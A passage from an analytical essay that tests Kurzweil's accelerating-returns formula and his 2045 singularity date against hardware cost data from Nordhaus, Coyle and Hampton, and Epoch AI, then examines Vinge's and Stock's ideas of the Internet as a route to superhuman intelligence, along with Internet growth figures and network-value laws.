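The constant c₁ gives the computing power that a unit of knowledge makes possible, and c₂ gives the knowledge that a unit of computing power adds per year. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge then grows at the constant percentage rate c₁c₂, so

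W = W₀ · e^(c₁c₂t)

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. V is proportional to W, so it grows exponentially too, with a doubling time of 0.69/(c₁c₂).

This result depends on the assumption that a computer twice as powerful adds knowledge twice as fast, however much engineers already know. In Sandberg's equation X′ = g · X^φ, this means setting φ to exactly 1. If each advance made the next one slightly harder to find, φ would be below 1 and growth would be slower than exponential. Kurzweil calls the model conservative because inventions multiply one another's effects. For example, a better way of wiring circuits and a better processor design each improve the computer by some factor, and the two factors multiply. This is a good reason to think that knowledge yields more computing power than the first equation allows, but not that new knowledge stays equally easy to find.

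To get double-exponential growth, Kurzweil added N, the resources that people devote to computing, and assumed that they grow exponentially as well:

N = c₃ · e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

Here c₃ is the starting level of resources and c₄ is their growth rate. Substituting for N and V gives dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃ · e^(c₄t) · W. The percentage growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂c₃ · e^(c₄t), which is itself growing exponentially. Adding up this growth from the start to time t gives

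W = W₀ · exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) · (e^(c₄t) − 1)]

(Kurzweil leaves out the −1, which only changes the meaning of W₀.)

The growth rate of knowledge always equals c₁c₂N, so it rises and falls with the budget. If spending levels off, growth returns to an ordinary exponential, and if spending falls, progress slows. A forecast of double-exponential growth is therefore partly a forecast that spending on computing will keep growing exponentially.

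Kurzweil states the law as if people spend more because computers have improved, but in his equations spending grows with time alone. This matters because if spending (N) were proportional to knowledge (W), knowledge would grow at a rate proportional to W² and become infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil rejects that outcome because matter and energy seem to be finite and because the data look double-exponential to him. He also gets a double exponential without N by adding a term for network effects, W ln W.

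### The forecasting formula

Kurzweil took his dates from a curve with the same general shape as the model, using constants that match the machines of the twentieth century. If S is the number of calculations per second that 1,000 dollars buys, the formula is

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The formula gives the calculations per second that a thousand dollars buys as 10 raised to the exponent 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11, where 3.4 is 20.40/6.00. For 1900, the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, or about one calculation every 28 hours. For 2000, it is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, or about 2.5 billion calculations per second. For 2023, 3.4^1.23 is about 4.5, so the exponent is about 16, or 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

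The doubling time at any date is 4.1 years divided by 3.4^((year − 1900)/100), so it falls by a factor of 3.4 per century.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5 | 4.1 |
| 1950 | 10^0.1 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 10^9.4 | 1.2 |
| 2023 | 10^16.0 | 0.9 |
| 2026 | 10^17.0 | 0.9 |
| 2045 | 10^24.4 | 0.7 |
| 2049 | 10^26.2 | 0.7 |

The curve fits the model's equations but implies oddly slow growth in resources. Its growth rate rises by 1.2% a year, and in the model the growth rate rises exactly as fast as N, so N should also have grown by 1.2% a year. According to Kurzweil, semiconductor industry revenue grew by 18% a year between 1958 and 2002. Revenue is only a rough stand-in for N, and inflation accounts for part of the increase. But at 18% a year, N would have grown more than a thousandfold over those 44 years, and so would the model's rate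 of improvement, while the curve's rate rises by only about 70%. Spending must therefore have produced far less acceleration than the equations predict, perhaps because each advance was harder than the one before.

To turn the curve into dates, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶, an estimate of what it takes to reproduce the work of the brain's regions without copying each neuron in detail. The formula reaches both numbers around 2023, because by then computing power doubles in less than a year. He multiplied 10¹⁶ by ten billion people to get 10²⁶ for all of humanity, which the formula reaches in about 2049. By the same formula, one cent buys the computing capacity of one brain in about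 2037, when 1,000 dollars buys 10²¹ calculations per second.

Kurzweil also gave a much higher estimate of 10¹⁹ calculations per second for a simulation that includes the detailed behavior of every neuron and connection. This figure moves the projected date for matching the brain only to about 2031. At a steady 18-month doubling time, a thousandfold error would shift the date by 15 years, but here it shifts the date by about nine because the doublings keep getting shorter.

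Starting from the formula's value for 2000 and keeping the doubling time constant shows how much the dates depend on these shrinking doubling times.

| Doubling time after 2000 | $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ (one brain) | $1,000 buys 10²⁶ (all human brains) |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking, as in the formula | 2023 | 2049 |
| 1.2 years | 2026 | 2066 |
| 18 months | 2033 | 2083 |
| 2 years | 2044 | 2110 |

The forecast date for matching a single human brain hardly depends on further acceleration, since holding the doubling time at its 2000 level delays it by only three years. The same change delays the date for matching all human brains by 17 years. The case for the later date is therefore much weaker, even though both dates come from the same formula.

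In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil also counted neural-network calculations instead of ordinary computer instructions for the years from 2000 onwards, because he expected them to dominate in imitations of the brain. He thought they were at least 100 times cheaper, especially on specialised analog circuits, and that this brought forward the date for matching the brain's computing capacity by about six years. For ordinary calculations, that date would be about 2029. The change of unit makes the formula hard to compare with real machines. Kurzweil's own computer of 2004, for example, performed about a billion ordinary instructions per second for every 1,000 dollars it cost, roughly a twenty-fifth of the formula's value for that year.

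### How Kurzweil arrived at 2045

Kurzweil describes the singularity as a nearly vertical phase of exponential growth that looks like a break only to people with today's minds. He does not expect growth to become infinite, so his curve has no vertical asymptote at which to date the singularity. He had to choose a level of growth to mark it instead.

Kurzweil assumed that by the early 2030s, 1,000 dollars would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, about as many as all human brains together. He did not count this as the singularity, because it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly. By the mid-2040s, he expected 1,000 dollars to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. At the same spending, a year's new machines would perform 10³⁵, a billion times as many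 as all human brains. He considered that profound enough, so he set the date of the singularity at 2045.

These numbers do not match Kurzweil's own formula, which reaches 10¹⁷ in 2026 and 10²⁶ only in 2049. Going from 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in 2045 would require price-performance to double every six months or faster, but the formula's doubling time is still about eight months in 2045. Under the formula, a trillion dollars buys about 24 million times the computing power of all human brains in 2045, and a billion times that power only in 2049. His other statements differ as well. In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) expected 1,000 dollars to buy a thousand times the power of a human brain by 2030, which is a hundred times the figure he used to derive the 2045 date.

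The choice of a billion times the capacity of all human brains as the threshold is a bigger problem than this arithmetic. AI Impacts (2015), in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructed the calculation and found it unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not already be disruptive. It thought a billion might make sense as an upper bound, a level by which something dramatic should have happened. If spending is a trillion dollars a year, the formula predicts that new machines will match all human brains in 2026, reach a million times that capacity in about 2042 and reach a billion times in about 2049. The hardware trend gives no reason to choose one of these levels over the others, so it cannot by itself support a date as precise as 2045.

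AI Impacts also noticed that Kurzweil compares the computers produced in one year with all living brains, when he should count every computer still in use. Correcting this mistake would make the date only about half a year earlier. Under the formula, price-performance in the 2040s grows about 2.7-fold each year, so even if every older machine still worked, total computing capacity would be about 1.6 times that of the latest year's machines.

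In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept 2045 as his date for the singularity and repeated that exponential growth does not imply infinity. The publisher describes 2045 as the date by which people will be able to connect their brains to AI and enhance their intelligence a millionfold. That is a different event from a year's production of computers with a billion times the power of all human brains, which has the same date.

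### The sixth technology

In 2001, Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 at the latest. For that year, the formula gives 10^14.7 calculations per second per 1,000 dollars, about a twentieth of his lower figure for a brain. All of his dates for brain-equivalent hardware in a 1,000-dollar computer therefore fall after he expected the existing technology to run out. From that level, reaching 10^26 would take 37 more doublings, which would have to come from a sixth technology or its successors.

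Kurzweil called it obvious that this technology would be three-dimensional computing. Chips are flat, he reasoned, while the brain makes up for its slow signals by packing connections into three dimensions. His candidates included layered silicon chips and circuits made from carbon nanotubes, which already worked in laboratories. He thought a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry could be a million times as powerful as a human brain.

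Kurzweil's main evidence that a successor technology will arrive in time is that one always had before. His five technologies give only four takeovers. If one knew nothing else and treated these as independent trials, Laplace's rule of succession would give a fifth takeover a probability of five in six. Even this is probably too high, because Kurzweil would have had no century-long trend to explain if one of the takeovers had failed. His equations also don't model the arrival of new technologies. They assume that knowledge always turns into computing power at the same rate, which would stop being true if engineers reached the end of one S-curve with no other to move to.

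Kurzweil argues that successors appear when they do because companies fund research into alternatives as a technology matures, and because the next technology is usually already in use in some niche. In the 1950s, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further. By about 1960, transistors had a strong market in portable radios and were ready to replace tubes in computers. This example shows how a trend can outlast a technology, and it makes the four takeovers look less like luck. However, laboratory nanotube circuits were much further from replacing chips than the transistors in mass-produced radios were from replacing tubes.

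Kurzweil's history of inventions includes a stage he calls "the false pretenders", in which a newcomer seems about to replace an established technology but fails because it lacks something essential. For example, the cassette tape did not displace the vinyl record, but the compact disc later did. Kurzweil says the old technology's victory is usually short. But a ten-year delay would push back every later date in a forecast by at least ten years, so a forecaster needs to know both that a successor will come and when it will be ready.

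Kurzweil answers the objection that growth always runs out of resources by arguing that an evolutionary process draws on two resources that are "relatively unbounded". One is the order it has already built up, such as the software that engineers use to design new chips. The other is the variety around it, which in technology comes from human ingenuity and changing markets. He also argues that the physical limits of computing are far off, since a kilogram of matter could perform around 10⁴² calculations per second without producing much heat. That is 10¹⁶ times the computing power that he expected 1,000 dollars to buy in the mid-2040s. These arguments are good evidence that physics won't stop the trend before the dates he forecasts, but they do not show that engineers will find an affordable way to use the computing capacity that physics allows in time.

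In his most general answer, Kurzweil compares technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of a single molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behavior of the whole gas very well. He argues that the progress of a whole field of technology is similarly predictable, even though nobody can tell which company or design will win. In a talk that the Long Now Foundation summarized as *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), he showed that the dot-com boom and bust left no visible mark on the growth of US online sales.

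The comparison with a gas works well for the success or failure of single companies, because one company's bad luck hardly affects the others, but much less well for the end of a technology. A gas is predictable because the irregular movements of an enormous number of molecules cancel out, whereas chipmakers all depend on the same physics and reach the same limits at about the same time. Kurzweil points out that disk drives also improved exponentially, although they store data magnetically and different engineers and companies developed them. That is some evidence of a wider pattern, but a better disk drive cannot replace a processor that has stopped improving.

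## Whether computing has kept to the projected curve

Kurzweil's formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* implies that 1,000 dollars would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023 and 10¹⁷ in 2026. The formula concerns only the number of calculations a dollar buys. People also use "computing power" to mean the number of transistors on a chip, the speed of the chip's clock, or the total amount of hardware in use. These four measures have grown at very different rates since about 2005, so a test of the formula has to keep them separate.

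### Transistor counts

In 1965, Moore observed that the number of components on the most economical chips had doubled every year. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years, and by then he was describing the most complex chips instead. Other writers introduced the popular figure of 18 months and then applied it to processor power and to the price of computing. Tuomi traced this history in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) and checked each version of the law against the data.

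Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. Doubling every 18 months would have produced about 1.5 billion, while doubling every two years would have produced about 52 million. Tuomi fitted doubling times of 22 months for the first decade, 33 months after the 80386 processor of the 1980s, and 54 months for the early Pentium families. Transistor counts then jumped because Intel put memory on the processor chip, and memory packs transistors more densely than processors do.

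Tuomi concluded that Moore's law "never was valid". His figures refute the version with an 18-month doubling time, but a two-year doubling time describes those 29 years quite well as an average. Kurzweil based his 2003 reply to Tuomi on the example of his own computers.

Tuomi's case on prices is weaker than he made it look. Studies available around 1990 found that computer prices, adjusted for quality, had fallen by 20 to 30% a year. He converted this to halving times of 45 and 32 months, but those are the doubling times of something that rises by 20 or 30% a year. A price that falls by 20% a year halves in about 37 months, and one that falls by 30% halves in about 23. Both are still longer than 18 months. Desktop computer prices only halved faster than that in the late 1990s, when they fell by about 41% a year.

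The two-year doubling of transistor counts lasted longer than Kurzweil or Tuomi expected. If counts had doubled every two years from the Pentium 4 onward, a chip in 2022 would have 86 billion transistors. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released that year, has 80 billion, although it is a different kind of processor on a much larger piece of silicon.

### Why clock speeds stalled

A chip's clock sets how fast it carries out its steps. For decades, engineers could speed up the clock whenever they shrank the transistors, thanks to Dennard scaling, the rule that a chip's power consumption depends on its area and not on how many transistors it holds, so that twice as many transistors could fit in the same space without producing more heat. This required lowering the voltage as transistors shrank, but at very low voltages transistors leak too much current. According to *Twenty-first century progress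 in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), Dennard scaling ended around 2004, and clock speeds stalled soon afterwards because chips could not get rid of the extra heat.

Manufacturers kept adding transistors but used them to build several processors, or cores, on one chip. This helps with work that a programmer can divide up, but it does little for a calculation in which each step depends on the result of the previous one. Using standard industry tests, Coyle and Hampton found that after 2005 the speed of processors on a single task improved more slowly, while the number of tasks they could finish in a given time kept growing at about the old rate until around 2015.

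Graphics processing units (GPUs) take this approach much further. Their makers designed them to draw images, which requires doing the same simple calculation for many points at once. Neural networks use the same sort of arithmetic in bulk, so AI developers could keep benefiting from extra transistors after clock speeds stopped rising.

### The price of a calculation

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) provides the longest record of the cost of calculation. Nordhaus, an economist, collected data on 253 devices, from hand calculation and the abacus to the computers of 2006, and compared each with a person who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. He then worked out the cost of owning and running each machine. Between 1850 and 2006, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion.

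The table converts his growth rates into cost-halving times and compares them with the doubling time that Kurzweil's formula gives for the middle of each period.

| Period | Cost halves in (Nordhaus) | Doubling time in Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | over 100 years | 4.1 years in 1900, 2.4 in 1945 |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
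| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

After 1945, computing progress matched the projected curve fairly well on average, though Nordhaus found a much bumpier path. A forecaster with his data in 1985 would have seen four decades of slowing progress, but by 1995 would have seen the fastest progress on record.

Kurzweil's and Nordhaus's figures disagree badly for the years before 1945. Nordhaus found hardly any progress until a sharp break around 1944, and the best machines before the war were only ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He warned that his early figures could contain large errors. If he is roughly right, though, the trend began with electronic computers and has continued through two changes of technology (from vacuum tubes to transistors, and from transistors to integrated circuits), not the four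 that Kurzweil counted. That leaves less evidence that a new technology will always arrive in time to continue the trend.

Nordhaus's series also shows how badly some sceptics misjudged the 1990s. In November 1996, Yudkowsky wrote on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology, that computer power doubles every two years. Leitl (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, replied, "We're in the saturation zone already." He complained that memory was hardly getting faster and that programs used up every gain. He expected one more jump when massively parallel machines became common, then a wait for nanotechnology. He was right that parallel machines would matter, but by Nordhaus's figures the cost of a calculation fell more than 400-fold over the next ten years.

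Predictions that Moore's law would end were common. In *LESS IS MOORE*, a reprint of an April 2005 column, Pountain (2012) called making them a rite of passage for technology journalists and admitted to having done it himself in 1997. Intel's first dual-core Pentium had prompted a new round of these predictions, although only the rise in clock speeds had ended.

Prices did slow down eventually. Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022, using tests of high-end server processors and separate data on GPUs:

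| Period | Cost halves in, ordinary processors | Cost halves in, GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 1.5 years | no data |
| 2005–2015 | 3.4 years | 2.1 years, from 2006 |
| 2015–2022 | 21 years | 3.7 years |

(They print their rates as percentages, but these are changes in a base-10 logarithm, so their 1.4% for ordinary processors after 2015 means that the cost fell by about 3% a year.)

The 21-year figure is an average over four tests and exaggerates the slowdown. On one of the four, the cost of computing rose, perhaps because of growing demand and the chip shortages after 2020. On the two tests that measure how much work a processor completes, the cost halved every six to seven years. Still, doubling times grew longer for both kinds of chip, while under Kurzweil's formula they should have fallen below one year.

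### The formula against recent hardware

Recent AI hardware is the most favorable test of the formula, because it does more arithmetic per dollar than ordinary computers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles data on 500 large AI systems. The largest in March 2025 was Colossus, which belonged to Elon Musk's company xAI. It contained 200,000 Nvidia chips, cost about 7 billion dollars in hardware and could perform 1.98 × 10²⁰ operations per second on 16-bit numbers (numbers stored as 16 binary digits). That is 2.8 × 10¹³ operations per second for every 1,000 dollars. A cluster that Meta built from about 25,000 chips in 2024 has almost the same ratio of speed to cost.

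The chips alone can be cheaper. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, puts Google's TPU v6e at 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. If a calculation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit-operations, $1,000 buys about 2.3 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

| Hardware | Operations per second per $1,000 | Kurzweil's formula | Shortfall in orders of magnitude | Year in which the formula reaches this level |
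|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta cluster, 2024 | 2.7 × 10¹³ | 10^16.4 | 2.9 | 2014 |
| Colossus, 2025 | 2.8 × 10¹³ | 10^16.7 | 3.3 | 2014 |
| TPU v6e, chip only, against 2026 | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 10^17.0 | 2.7 | 2017 |

Real hardware is about 500 to 2,000 times below the formula, or eight to eleven years behind it. The TPU is still 44 times too expensive to meet the 2023 forecast. At Colossus prices, the 10¹⁶ calculations per second that Kurzweil estimates for one brain cost about $350,000 instead of the $1,000 he forecast.

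Uncertainty about prices is too small to explain the gap. Pilz and colleagues think their cost estimates are within a factor of three of the truth in 90% of cases, and inflation since 2005 accounts for less than a factor of two. Nvidia's profit explains some of the gap. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia charges a relatively high margin, which is one reason Google's chip looks so much better. On the other hand, these speeds are theoretical maximums, and Pilz and colleagues assume that large training runs achieve about 40% of them.

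Deciding what counts as a calculation is harder, because a chip can do more operations per second if each one handles fewer digits. The answer therefore depends on the precision chosen. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku are similarly fast on the standard supercomputer test, which uses 64-bit numbers, but Eagle is almost seven times as fast on 8-bit numbers. Arithmetic speed also does not measure how quickly a machine can move data. An index that Epoch AI published in November 2026 compares AI hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as by arithmetic speed.

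The TPU still falls short of the formula's forecast at any reasonable choice of precision. Even if every bit-operation counted as a full calculation, it would deliver 3.6 × 10¹⁵ per 1,000 dollars, a third of the forecast for 2023 and about a thirtieth of the forecast for 2026.

Part of the shortfall existed from the start, because Kurzweil's own 2004 computer was already well below his curve. A steady doubling every 18 months from that machine's billion instructions per second per 1,000 dollars would have given 1.6 × 10¹³ for 2025, quite close to the figure for Colossus. This comparison is generous, because it switches from general-purpose instructions to 16-bit arithmetic on specialised chips. For GPUs alone, at constant precision, Coyle and Hampton's figures imply that the cost of computing halved only about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2022. Still, the comparison with Colossus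 suggests that forecasters who assumed an ordinary exponential were much closer than those who assumed an accelerating one, provided the work they had in mind suits AI chips.

### How much of the growth is spending

The total amount of AI computing has grown much faster than the amount a dollar buys. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, doubling every nine months. About half of this growth came from more chips and half from better ones. But better chips also cost more, and the hardware cost of these systems grew 1.9-fold a year. Speed thus doubled 1.3 times a year and spending 0.9 times, so spending accounts for about 70% of the growth.

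In more recent figures for the whole market, cheaper calculation accounts for a larger share of the growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI (2026), the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. The rest of the growth, slightly more than half, must come from spending, which would have to rise about 1.7-fold a year. An earlier item in *Data Insights* found that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, which points to a similar rate.

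The 49% rate may give Kurzweil's model some support. In his equations, more money for computing makes price-performance grow faster, and 49% is well above the 21% a year that Coyle and Hampton's GPU figures imply for 2015 to 2022. But their figures are for 32-bit arithmetic, and AI chips have gained most at lower precisions, so the two rates are not really comparable. Even at 49% a year, performance per dollar takes 21 months to double, whereas the formula now requires about 11, so real hardware is falling further behind the curve every year.

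The computing used in the largest training runs has grown faster still, by a factor of four to five a year. Companies have built bigger machines and also lengthened the runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Pilz and colleagues calculate that at this rate the largest runs would last about 16 months in 2030, which is probably longer than is worthwhile, because a company that waits can start with better chips and methods.

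The growth of AI supercomputers so far shows no sign of slowing. Pilz and colleagues extended their trends and projected that the leading system would have the computing power of about 500,000 H100 chips in June 2026 and a million a year later. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, had the computing power of 1.5 million.

Spending can't grow at this rate for very long. The leading AI supercomputer of 2019 cost about 200 million dollars, and if the trend continues, the leading one in 2030 will cost about 200 billion. This thousandfold increase in spending would by itself double computing power ten times. After another thousandfold increase, a single machine would cost 200 trillion dollars, which is more than the world produces in a year.

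Electricity may limit growth sooner than money does. The power needed by the leading systems doubled every year, from 13 megawatts in 2019 to about 300 in 2025. If the trend continues, they will need 9 gigawatts in 2030, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. Pilz and colleagues considered two million chips and a cost of 200 billion dollars feasible by then, but they expected power to become the main constraint. Companies can spread a training run across several sites when one can't supply enough power, as Google reportedly did for Gemini 1.0, but this doesn't remove the chips' total demand for electricity.

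If budgets stopped growing but chips kept improving at the recent rate, the computing power that companies buy each year would double every 21 months instead of every nine. If electricity were the limit, growth would depend on how much arithmetic a chip can do per watt. Pilz and colleagues found that this improved by 34% a year, so the largest machines would double in speed about every 28 months.

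## Growth in connectivity as a second route

In the 1993 essay, Vinge listed research projects that might use computers to make people more intelligent. One was to use the worldwide Internet as a combined human and machine tool. He thought progress there was faster than in anything else on the list and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". This route does not require a computer as powerful as a human brain, because the network already connects millions of people.

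### Vinge's case for the Internet

Vinge argued that people become more intelligent, in a sense, whenever they get better at finding or sharing information. He expected this to be a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, because the human brain already solves the hardest design problems. On the Internet, connectivity, bandwidth, archive size and computer speed were all increasing, and each makes the others more useful. For example, a large archive helps more when people can search it quickly, as does a fast link when it reaches more people. Vinge compared the result to the biologist Lynn Margulis's view of the biosphere as a data processor, but said the Internet ran a million times faster and had millions of intelligent humans as its parts.

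Vinge's main evidence was USENET, a worldwide system of discussion groups. He believed that the computer systems of the day would have broken down under their own complexity without the "group mind" that USENET gave the people who maintained them. In a more modest example from the notes to his essay, he asked on the net for the source of a remark by Good. People pointed him to several related works, but he still had not found the source when he published.

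Vinge also wrote that if networks reached into enough everyday devices, it might seem "as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". In his September 2005 talk, he again listed an Internet that attains "unquestioned life and intelligence" as a separate path. This is a much stronger claim than the one about USENET, in which people do the thinking and the network only helps them combine it.

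Neither claim includes a threshold. A forecaster who extrapolates computer speed can compare it with a rough estimate of the brain's computing power. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how many users or how much bandwidth a superhuman network would need, so forecasters could not derive a date for the singularity from Internet growth, even if that growth were perfectly regular.

### Stock's global organism

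In *Metaman* (1993), the writer Gregory Stock argued that humanity and its machines already form a single living thing, which he called Metaman. He thought trade, transport and telecommunications had bound people together as tightly as the single cells that once joined to form animals. In passages that organism.earth reprints, Stock describes science, government and business as Metaman's "brain", because these networks combine human thought with computer calculation. He expected Metaman to have a mind of its own once its information was mostly stored electronically and was as easy to manipulate as the patterns in a human brain. He thought it might eventually develop a kind of planetary consciousness.

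The picture of society as an organism is much older than computers. The Kirkus review of Stock's *Metaman* mentions Herbert Spencer, Teilhard de Chardin and ancient Greek thought as precedents. Moravec, in *Mankind Unified, Transcended*, found Stock's case convincing but raised two objections. A single organism could lose everything in one failure, and Moravec saw hints of this danger in global depressions and nationwide power failures. He also thought Stock greatly overstated the long-term importance of people, who would not remain competitive parts of the organism for long. If Moravec was right about people, the network route eventually becomes the hardware route, because machines would do most of the network's thinking.

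Stock's book persuaded Vinge that such a transition was more plausible than he had thought. In the 1998 debate with Finney and colleagues, he recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference saying that this version of the singularity had happened centuries ago. Damien Sullivan, another participant, argued much the same. He pointed out that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet companies build them. Language, money, writing and law already link people into organisations that produce things no individual mind could grasp. Direct links between brains would make these organisations more efficient, but he expected the process to be the same in kind.

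Sullivan's argument creates a problem for the network route. If a well-organised group of people counts as a superhuman intelligence, then superhuman intelligence has existed for a long time without causing the break that Vinge predicted. If it does not count, proponents of the network route need to explain what a larger or faster network would add. Vinge answered in 2005 that humanity as a whole is already "a greater-than-human source of wisdom", and that technology can draw on it step by step. This is plausible, but it describes gradual improvement and gives no reason to expect a sudden transition.

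### Hosts and users in the 1990s

In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (1998) collected counts of Internet hosts, meaning computers with their own address on the network, and estimates of the traffic on the main US long-distance lines, or backbones. The number of hosts grew from 213 in August 1981 to 29.7 million in January 1998, which is 17 doublings in a little over 16 years, or one about every 11 and a half months.

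| Year | Hosts | US backbone traffic in December, terabytes per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 313,000 | 1.0 |
| 1991 | 617,000 | 2.0 |
| 1992 | 1.1 million | 4.4 |
| 1993 | 2.1 million | 8.3 |
| 1994 | 3.9 million | 16.3 |
| 1995 | 9.5 million | unknown |
| 1996 | 16.1 million | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 29.7 million | 3,000 |

(Host counts are for October up to 1994 and for the following January after that.)

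In 2001, Kurzweil used the host count to explain why exponential growth takes people by surprise. In the 1980s the Internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, and hardly anybody outside the field noticed. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million, also in two years, and everybody noticed. The growth rate was the same both times, so anyone who had plotted the numbers on a logarithmic scale could have predicted the second jump.

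The comparison explains the surprise well, but the counts don't quite fit it. Interpolating between the counts that Coffman and Odlyzko give puts the rise from 20,000 to 80,000 hosts at only about a year and a half. The same survey found 19.5 million hosts in July 1997 and only about 72 million in January 2000. The later rise therefore took more than two and a half years, so growth was already slowing when Kurzweil wrote.

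The number of users grew even faster for a few years. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy*, published in April 1998, three million people used the Internet in 1994 and more than 100 million did by the end of 1997. Radio took 38 years to reach 50 million people and television took 13, while the Internet took four years after it opened to the general public.

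These figures seem to confirm Vinge's expectation that ideas would spread ever faster as the singularity approached, a symptom he told his readers to look for. He had the impression that radical ideas that once took decades to become familiar now took about eighteen months. But Odlyzko found in *Internet growth* that new products and services still took about ten years to become widespread, even on the Internet. He regarded the Web and its browsers as an exception.

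### The myth that traffic doubled every 100 days

The Department of Commerce also reported that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would be a 12-fold increase each year. Its source was UUNET, one of the largest backbone companies. In *off-topic*, a post to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) traced the reference to a white paper from the software company Inktomi, which credited Mike O'Dell of UUNET.

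Backbone companies kept their traffic figures to themselves, so Coffman and Odlyzko estimated the total for the end of 1997 in several ways:

- About 20 million home accounts were online for 25 hours a month and received roughly 5,000 bits per second. This comes to 1,000 terabytes a month, and they expected office computers to at least double it.
- The public exchange points, where networks hand traffic to one another, carried 1,200 terabytes a month. If this was 30% of the total, the total was 4,000.
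- The telephone company MCI carried about 740 terabytes a month. If its share was between 20% and 30%, the total was between 2,500 and 3,700.

These methods rely on guesses about market shares, but their estimates agree within a factor of two. They imply that traffic had gone back to doubling about once a year, as it had in the early 1990s. In 1995 and 1996, however, it had grown about 100-fold, doubling every 110 days. The 100-day figure was nearly right for those two exceptional years, when millions of people started using the Web and pages came to include many more pictures. The figure came from a white paper that used no data from after 1996, but people kept repeating it for years.

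Odlyzko showed that Internet traffic could not have kept doubling every three months for long. At that rate, it would have grown almost 17 million-fold from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, and half a billion users would each have been receiving 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most users had modems with a top speed of 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day.

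Executives cited the myth as proof that the supply of optical fibre could not keep up with demand, and Odlyzko thought it had helped inflate the bubble in technology shares. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil used Odlyzko's figures instead of the myth, according to the source note for his chart *Internet Data Traffic, Bytes per Year*.

Odlyzko's data also show why bandwidth is a poor measure of how much people communicate. Between 1996 and 2001, the Swiss academic network SWITCH increased the capacity of its link to the United States by 165% a year, but traffic from the United States grew by only 88% a year. Tripling the link's capacity at the end of 1998 had little effect on traffic. People needed time to find new uses for the network, however much capacity they had.

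### Turning connections into value

Forecasters who expect networks to transform society need a way to estimate a network's effect from its size. The best-known rule comes from Robert Metcalfe, an inventor of the Ethernet standard for linking computers. A network with n members allows n(n − 1)/2 pairs to communicate, so he took its value to be proportional to n². The computer scientist David Reed argued in 1999 that this rule leaves out groups. A network's n members can form 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more, so the value of a network that lets people form groups should grow like 2ⁿ.

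Bob Briscoe, Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly rejected both rules in *Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong* (2006). Metcalfe's rule treats all connections as equally valuable, but most people care a great deal about a few contacts and very little about nearly everyone else. Suppose that a user's second most valuable contact is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The value of the network to that user is then proportional to

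1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1)

which is close to the natural logarithm of n when n is large. With n users, the total is proportional to n ln n.

The number of Internet users rose from about one billion in 2005 to two billion in 2010. The rules disagree enormously about what this did to the network's value:

| Rule | Growth in total value from 1 to 2 billion users | Growth in value per user |
|---|---|---|
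| n ln n | 2.07-fold | 3% |
| n² (Metcalfe) | 4-fold | 100% |
| 2ⁿ (Reed) | by a factor with 301 million digits | by a factor with 301 million digits |

Reed's count of possible groups is correct, but nobody could use more than a tiny fraction of them. Under his rule, the billion-and-first user doubles the value of the Internet. Metcalfe's rule is less extreme, but it still implies that everyone online in 2005 found the Internet twice as valuable five years later simply because more people had joined. Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly pointed out that if this were true, network companies would be eager to connect their networks, since two equal networks would double their combined value by merging. In practice, large companies have often refused to connect with small ones.

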